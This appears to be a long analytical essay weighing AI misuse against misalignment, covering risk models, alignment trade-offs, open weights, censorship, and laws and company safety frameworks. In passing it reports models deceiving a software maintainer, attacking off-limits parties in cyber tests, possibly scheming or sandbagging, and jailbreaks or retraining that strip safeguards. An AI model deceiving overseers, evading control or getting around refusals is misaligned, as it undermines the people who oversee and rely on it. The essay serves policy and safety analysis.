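The method also has weaknesses. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not with the original conversations. They also didn't check the later step, where models decided what each pair disagreed about. The finding on values is especially prone to error because the models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that guests left unstated.

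Values may also matter more in deciding which risk to put first than they did in these debates. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, rather than people who would put misuse first with people who would put misalignment first. Two people can agree that both extinction and mass fraud are bad, and agree on every probability, yet disagree about how much to give up for people alive now rather than for future generations.

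An experiment with a very different method supports the main finding. In *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work together for weeks to find out why. The participants had ample opportunity to uncover hidden differences in values, but Koçak and colleagues report that these disagreements, too, were mainly about forecasts and about what causes what.

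These disagreements are still hard to settle. The concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The participants looked for short-term developments that would bring the groups closer. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

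## How reducing one risk can raise the other

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on one risk often affects the other, and this makes the two harder to rank. An AI far more capable than people might take power from its operators if it doesn't follow their instructions. If it follows them faithfully, the operators hold that power and could use it against everyone else. A would-be dictator needs a system that reliably carries out a plan, so better alignment removes an obstacle to misuse.

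An AI could be aligned with the goals of everyone whose interests matter, so the trade-off doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment" alone. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this offers little protection in practice, since anyone able to retrain the system could replace those goals with their own. The strength of the trade-off therefore depends on the technique and on who can use it.

### A small model of total risk

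Let *a* be the chance that operators control the system, *t* the risk of catastrophe if they don't, and *m* the risk if they do. Then:

*Total risk = (1 − a)t + am*

The first part is the risk from losing control, and the second is the risk from misuse. The values in the table are invented, and *t* is 0.5 throughout.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* = 0.6, *m* = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
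| *a* = 0.9, *m* = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| *a* = 0.9, *m* = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Better control is worthwhile here because it cuts the total risk by more than a quarter. But the risk from misuse grows by half and makes up more than three-quarters of the remaining risk. Better control would increase the total only if *m* were larger than *t*, that is, if people in charge of such a system were more dangerous than the system by itself.

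Progress on either problem also makes work on the other more valuable. Cutting *m* from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the total by 0.06 when *a* is 0.6, but by 0.09 when *a* is 0.9. Raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the total by 0.09 when *m* is 0.2, but by 0.12 when *m* is 0.1. Success in alignment research is therefore a reason to spend more on preventing misuse.

The model holds *m* constant when control improves. If the technique that raises *a* to 0.9 also makes misuse easy enough to push *m* above 0.3, the total ends up higher than it started. The model also counts both catastrophes as equally bad.

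It also treats control as all or nothing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a partly aligned system might be safe enough not to take over, yet too unreliable for a dictator's plans. Such a system could also carry both risks, because it might still take over and might follow a malicious order well enough to cause one disaster.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals but won't necessarily follow them if they change, while a dynamically aligned system will. If the operators later decide to stage a coup, a dynamically aligned system would go along with it, but a statically aligned one may not. However, static alignment can become misalignment as people's goals change, including for good reasons.

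Time also matters, because researchers might solve alignment once and for all, but every new person in charge may be tempted to misuse the system. If the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% a year, *m* is about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty.

Finally, the model leaves out harm from competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who don't put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the systems are aligned.

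### Which techniques help a misuser

Developers do much of their alignment work by training models on feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons which answers people prefer and grades the model being trained. In *constitutional AI*, a language model makes the comparisons, guided by written principles.

Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty make a model more likely to give out dangerous information, because it answers questions correctly. Harmlessness training works against this by teaching the model to refuse. But misusers can get around the refusals and keep the model's helpfulness. Some use *jailbreaks*, prompts that often exploit conflicts between being helpful and being harmless. Anyone who can retrain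 the model can also remove its refusals with very little extra training.

The table gives Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's conclusions about five approaches.

| Approach | What it does | Effect on misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards preferred answers, including refusals | Plausibly raises the risk |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest or less | Plausibly raises the risk, mainly from designers or anyone who has the model's weights |
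| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from outside | Lets whoever controls the system repurpose it |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Could prevent jailbreaks, with no direct route to misuse |
| AI control | Limits the damage a system can do even if it tries to evade its safeguards | Promising, but hard to implement without other downsides |

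The trade-off is clearest for corrigibility. Developers want to be able to correct a system's goals because they may make mistakes in training, but a general who seized the system could change its goals too. A system that protected its goals would resist both the general and a developer trying to fix a mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want researchers to find out whether stable goals could reduce misuse without adding too much risk of an AI takeover.

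A highly capable agent that wanted to prevent its own misuse would probably succeed most of the time. But customers don't want an assistant that resists them, and whoever controls the training can remove the resistance, as with military models trained to refuse unlawful orders. Some developers do want their models to refuse certain orders, even from the developers themselves. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) proposes ways to intervene against both misalignment and misuse while a model is running. It quotes guidelines for Anthropic's Claude that list a power grab by a group of people, including Anthropic itself, among the most catastrophic outcomes. A model that followed these guidelines could stop a rogue employee who can give it orders but can't retrain it.

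Some alignment work could make misalignment more dangerous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that researchers all call alignment: making systems do tasks reliably, keeping them from worsening social problems, and preventing them from taking over. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps with the first two. But people worried about a takeover may object that a more competent model that better understands its situation could also scheme against its overseers more effectively or deliberately do badly on tests. So if a company says only that it is spending more on alignment, people can't tell which danger it is reducing.

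### Alignment methods as tools for censorship

A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a government can use the same method to make it refuse to discuss a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, trace this problem through three stages of building and running a chatbot:

- Before training, developers filter the text that the model will learn from. This is expensive but has the deepest effect, because the model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later.
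- After the initial training, they use feedback or written principles to shape its answers. This costs less and lasts, although others may be able to undo it.
- While the model is running, they can add hidden instructions or a separate filter. This is cheap and takes effect at once, but it doesn't change what the model knows.

China provides examples of all three. Chinese models must refuse lists of questions, and companies filter "problematic" material out of the training text. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Western models also give answers that are censored to some extent when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the text available for training reflects Chinese censorship.

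A private owner can do something similar. After Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot Grok, its tone shifted and it promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of a change in its hidden instructions. This kind of control was easy but imprecise, since some changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

Alignment methods let a government offer a chatbot that helps with homework but won't discuss politics. Governments can also censor AI without these methods, for example by banning foreign models, as China does, but a ban leaves people without a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned systems also hurt people. They call for better tests of what models suppress, more openness about how companies train them, and competition among many providers.

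This complicates the case for robustness, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a good way to reduce the trade-off. Robustness makes it harder for users to misuse a model, but it also makes the model's rules more effective, whoever writes them. A model that nobody can jailbreak will keep banned history from a student as well as a bomb recipe from a terrorist. Ball and Hackemann discuss, but don't adopt, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like software for getting around internet censorship.

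### Open weights and central control

Developers can publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developers who keep the weights private can monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model, but they permanently lose these options if they publish.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how soon hacking skills spread in this way. In mid-2026, two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again. On tasks that both could always solve, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a closed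 model.

The gap gives defenders a few months to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can get similar skills without safeguards. But the comparison covered only hacking, and it can't show whether open models will catch up as quickly with the much larger advances that closed models made in April 2026.

Keeping the best models private creates the opposite problem, because it leaves them with a few companies and governments. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10,000 groups have a dangerous open model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10%. If only three organisations have the model and each has a 2% chance, that figure falls to about 6%. Central control makes a catastrophe less likely in this example, but the harm could be greater. A criminal group faces police and companies with equal or better AI,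 while there might be nobody able to stop a government with exclusive access, as in the coups that Davidson et al. describe. If the harm were twice as great under central control, central control would be the worse choice.

Releasing models openly has mixed effects on the risk of misalignment. Independent researchers can study an open model closely, and the AI Security Institute uses such models in some of its own safety research. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall every copy. A developer that keeps its model closed can withdraw it, provided that the developer notices the problem and the model doesn't prevent the withdrawal.

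Open weights also give some protection against the kind of change Musk made to Grok, because a newspaper that runs its own copy of a model decides what hidden instructions to give it. Open weights help much less against filtering of the training data, which leaves gaps in every copy.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't reach a general verdict on open release. Whether it is wise probably depends on the model. Openly releasing a model that is little use to criminals spreads power with little added risk, but the case for release weakens as models become able to carry out serious attacks on their own.

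### Measures that reduce both risks

A criminal and a misaligned agent can use many of the same skills. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with hacking safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models found their own way through a simulated company network where testers had not deliberately planted a route in. GPT-6 Astra had also tried to attack off-limits parties in the institute's earlier simulations.

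Fixing the flaw in a hospital's login page would therefore keep out both the gang's agent and the analyst's. Protecting a model's weights also reduces both risks, because it stops thieves from getting a copy they can retrain and makes it harder for a misaligned system to smuggle out a copy of itself.

In the model, such measures lower *t* and *m* together. Halving both cuts the total from 0.32 to 0.16 when *a* is 0.6, and from 0.23 to 0.115 when *a* is 0.9. The total falls by half whatever the value of *a*, so people who disagree about which risk is larger can still agree on such measures.

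Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many social measures could reduce one risk without raising the other. They suggest easing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess systems before release, making clear who is liable for harm, and checking who buys large amounts of computing power. People may disagree about how much each would help, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no clear reason to expect a trade-off, so they tend to favour such measures over narrow technical ones.

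Laws and institutions can't stop an AI that is able to overpower everyone and tries to do so, so they have to work before anyone releases it. Misuse leaves more points at which to intervene, because it depends on people's motives, access and resources. Some of the measures also need safeguards, because a government that checks who is using AI could learn which of its critics are using it.

### An AI without goals of its own

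*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) proposed a "Scientist AI" as a research assistant, a check on other AI systems and a tool for developing more capable AI safely. The latest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026), has three parts.

First, software labels the training data to separate claims from facts. If someone writes that a bridge is safe, the system learns that the person said so and has to work out separately whether it is true. This is meant to let the system explain people's goals without adopting them. Second, a *predictor* learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so it has no direct incentive to flatter or manipulate anyone. Third, separate code uses the predictions to block any answer or action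 whose predicted risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software update, which the code would allow only if the predicted risks were below a set limit.

The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose that hiding a plot takes 20 such underestimates, and that a predictor has a 10% chance of making each one by accident. If these errors are independent, the chance of making all 20 is one in a hundred billion billion. The actual proof is more general, but it depends on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are.

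Here, "safe" means safe according to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so the predictor could miss a hazard that is absent from the data, and the proof might not cover it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe what the labelling software must do but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

The proof doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. A plotter could ask which of a thousand plans for a coup is most likely to succeed, carry out the first step, report the result and ask again. Together, the plotter and the predictor would act much like an agent seeking power, even though the predictor itself has no goal of gaining power. The check for harm might stop an ordinary user from doing this, but it would do little to stop an owner who could raise the limit or remove the check.

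This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's broader point that making a system less agentic reduces the risk from misalignment but removes any chance that the system will resist misuse. Bengio recognises the problem and has warned that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop Scientist AI, has appointed a board partly to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research.

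LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception very unlikely. That may be true of the danger from hidden goals, but accuracy can increase the danger from misuse, since a plotter also benefits from knowing which plan will work.

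## How laws and company policies divide their attention

Researchers can leave the ranking of risks open, but legislators and companies have to decide which harms their rules cover. The main laws and company frameworks for advanced AI address weapons, hacking and loss of control in some detail. They do much less about state surveillance and almost nothing about job loss.

### What the rules cover

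The European Union's AI Act has the widest scope. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks that these developers should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers. The rules for high-risk uses were originally due to take effect that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying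 many of them to as late as December 2027.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most fraud is far too small to count. Even the total AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 were below $1 billion.

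New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would go further than either state's law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The federal law would override state law only on the safety functions it covers.

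China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, is guidance rather than law. It lists AI help with weapons, loss of control and job disruption as risks. China's binding rules for chatbots mostly govern content and include the political censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe.

Companies also write their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frameworks for severe risks. Most of these frameworks require the company to add safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks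 they publish, but gives them a lot of freedom over what to include.

A company can also weaken its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. Competitive pressure, the structural problem Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, thus changed a policy meant to prevent both misuse and misalignment.

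The table shows how each law or company policy addresses each source of harm. The company entries refer to Anthropic's February 2026 policy and the 2025 versions of the other two policies.

| Instrument | Misuse by users | Misuse by states or developers | Misalignment | Economic disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessments for weapons, hacking and manipulation | Bans some state uses, but exempts military and national security | Risk assessments for loss of control | Regulates hiring software, not job loss |
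| California's SB 53 | Published plans for catastrophic misuse | Protects whistleblowers, but excludes lawful federal activity | Plans and incident reports for loss of control | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | No specific limits on state use | Similar to California | Nothing |
| China's framework | Guidance on crime, weapons and false information | No real limits on the state | Guidance on loss of control | Names the risk, sets no duties |
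| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | No threshold for state surveillance | Covers sabotage by AI and automated AI research | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and hacking | No threshold for state surveillance | Threshold for AI self-improvement, with research on evading safeguards | Nothing |
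| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation | No threshold for state surveillance | Covers models that could undermine human control | Nothing |

Every instrument that addresses misalignment also addresses misuse by users, so fear of rogue AI has not pushed misuse out of the rules. The table understates how much law applies to misuse, because extortion and fraud were crimes long before AI. Police don't need an AI law to charge the gang that locks a hospital's records. It is harder to charge anyone when the analyst's agent crashes the server, because the analyst didn't intend a break-in.

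The rules in the misalignment column are also weaker than they look. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Mythos 5 deceived an outside software maintainer, and nobody was hurt. An identical attack during ordinary use would probably not have to be reported under either heading, even though it would be one of the clearest warnings available.

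### Surveillance by states and the loss of jobs

How the EU Act treats the interior ministry that flags protesters depends largely on exceptions. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Searching recorded footage for a face is a high-risk use, which is legal under certain conditions. If the ministry uses the system exclusively for national security, the Act doesn't apply.

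In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this would break the EU AI Act. Whether it would depended partly on how quickly police matched the faces, because the Act's ban on police facial recognition covers only live identification. The speed of the match makes little difference to a protester who is fined.

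California's law leaves a wider gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer therefore doesn't have to plan for what federal agencies may legally do with its model. Company frameworks don't fill this gap either. Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance were in its contract with the Defense Department, and the department demanded that Anthropic remove them.

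The gap has ordinary causes. A state legislature has little power over federal agencies, and EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security. Constitutions, courts and privacy laws also restrict surveillance, whether or not it uses AI. But many of those protections date from a time when watching a whole population required a huge staff, and an AI law that exempts national security doesn't update them.

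Rules about misuse by developers are a little stronger. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. These provisions could help catch an engineer who gives a model a secret loyalty, but they would help less if the chief executive had authorised the change.

Existing rules on job loss mostly require employers to disclose information. The EU Act will require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, such as one that allocates tasks or monitors performance, but it doesn't limit how many workers the system may replace. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers reporting mass layoffs whether automation played a part, but these reports don't count the young people whom firms never hired. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark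 Warner introduced in November 2025 would come closer to counting them, because it would also make firms report jobs they had left unfilled because of AI.

A safety framework can reasonably leave out job loss. Testing a model before release can reveal that it helps with bioweapons, but a model that drafts insurance letters well passes the test and may still displace people. Governments would have to respond through taxes, benefits, education or public jobs. The omission matters if people assume that a government's AI law is its whole policy on AI.

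### Britain's change from safety to security

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

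The announcement suggested a move towards human misuse, but the institute has continued to study misalignment. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with £15 million. The institute's researchers later investigated Mythos 5's attack. The institute also tests AI models' hacking skills, which matter for both risks.

So the institute dropped bias from its focus when it changed its name, but it did not choose misuse over machine agency. Bias already affects people and usually involves neither a criminal nor a system trying to escape control. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which suggests that the announcement partly described existing work. Publications are also an imperfect guide to priorities, because an investigation of one alarming incident may attract more notice than a year of quiet work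 with the police.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In the United States, most of the new promises are voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The terms amounted to telling companies to police themselves, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

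Dario Amodei now wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices that developers and societies make, for misuse and loss of control alike. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wants legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
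- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the proposed tests cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, so they address both misuse and misalignment. The speed limit mainly addresses loss of control. One version would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and the difference gives some idea of how much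 a company will do while its rivals are free to do less.

None of the five principles is aimed at job loss or state surveillance. Embedded evaluators might notice if a developer secretly trained a model to serve the company's leaders. But a government could misuse the power to block models. The administration that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, for example, could use it against a company it disliked. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but the process would help only if courts could enforce it quickly.

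Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different plan on the same day, 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their main concern is loss of control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control".

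The plan discussed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) would measure progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words has a perplexity of eight, and better predictors score lower. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that the plan doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

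A cap on capability would also limit the most dangerous forms of misuse, since a weaker model gives less help to someone designing a virus. It would do nothing about extortion and fraud, for which existing models are good enough. It also wouldn't determine who controls a model just below the limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but a shared cap would not protect against a government taking over one of the competitors.

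Earlier in November, France had gathered governments and companies behind a broader declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the countries as France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

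The Call covers frontier models in general, so its evaluations could help against misuse as well as misalignment. Its promise of shutdown mechanisms is more specific to loss of control, though a company could also shut down a model that criminals were using. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. The declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

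### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

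Fixed costs support part of Sacks's objection, because they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. But a law can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 2%. Amodei's proposal is also for frontier models, so Sacks's objection depends on how Congress would define "frontier model".

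Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter. A law that covers only the largest developers would exempt those models and leave the police to deal with criminals who use them.

Speed limits raise a different suspicion, because slowing everyone down could help whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. That is a good reason for outsiders not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supporting regulation but not wanting Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

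Sacks's charge is partly about the concentration of power. A badly designed safety law could reduce misalignment but leave fewer companies in control of the best AI. Licensed outside testers and exemptions for small firms would reduce that danger, but leaving the industry alone might not, since a few companies already dominate it.

By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen had found no new US laws and no real enforcement. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their Senate leaders promise to make AI a top priority, but President Trump can veto what they pass. For now, companies in the United States are subject to state laws and their own promises.

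### Whether rogue AI distracts from present harms

Many critics argue that warnings about rogue AI draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

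Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they probably would have noticed a large drop in concern.

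This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about killer robots leaves less for other risks. But the participants saw only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. Years of news coverage could have a different effect, for instance if editors replaced stories about biased hiring software with stories about extinction. The participants also rated their worry about each risk separately, so they never had to choose between them.

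Legislators and officials have to choose which harms to spend their time on. Suppose a committee has ten days for hearings on AI, and its members become more worried about loss of control but stay just as worried about fraud. If they give loss of control six days instead of two, fraud and everything else must share four days instead of eight. A survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would show no distraction, because the members' concern about fraud hasn't fallen. Research budgets involve the same tradeoff, unless the new concern brings in new money.

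Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on legislatures, and the available cases are mixed. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed both SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, and a law on AI companion chatbots that includes protections for children and for users at risk of suicide. So the state could deal with catastrophic and present harms in the same session. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers, but he said it was too broad, not that California had already dealt with AI.

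The British institute is a better example for the critics because the government explicitly dropped a present harm when it narrowed the institute's focus. But AI-assisted fraud and child abuse gained attention along with the larger threats. Whether a harm fit the idea of security mattered more than whether it was present or future.

### Machine agency and blame

Another criticism is that talk of machine agency shields companies. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the harms of AI come from the acts of people and corporations. They named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and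 the concentration of power, and wanted to make companies responsible for what their products produce.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the criticism in *The AI Con* (2025). They consider "AI" largely a marketing term and see those who promise a superintelligent future and those who fear one as fundamentally alike. Both groups make the products seem more powerful than they are and the technology seem to develop by itself. If a newspaper writes that "AI decided" to reject a benefit claim, readers may not ask which official bought the software or why nobody checked its decisions.

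The table gives this criticism some support. Two of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors named, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, belong mostly in its emptiest columns. Their argument explains the 2026 incidents less well. People at AISI and Anthropic made choices that allowed Mythos 5 to attack a real project, but to fix the model, engineers also need to know that a direct prohibition usually prevented the attack while information about the victim did not.

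Describing a system as an agent also doesn't have to excuse its maker. The owner of a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor, even though the tiger acted on its own. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling, the airline tried something like the excuse that critics fear, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

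Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so people can claim for injuries from defective AI without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026.

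These laws hold companies liable whether the harm came from misuse they failed to prevent or from a system's own objectives. This fits the views of the Delphi panel reported by Saeri and colleagues, which gave developers much of the responsibility for addressing AI risks and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them. But AB 316 still lets a company argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, and a company could plausibly use that defence when an AI agent behaves in a strange new way. The EU directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not lost job opportunities, such as when the job a graduate would have started in no longer exists.

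Public warnings about machine agency could make it harder for companies to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. A company that has told Congress its models might deceive people and escape control can't easily tell a court that nobody could have expected them to do so. The risk assessments and incident reports Amodei proposes might also help people suing Anthropic show that a harm was foreseeable.
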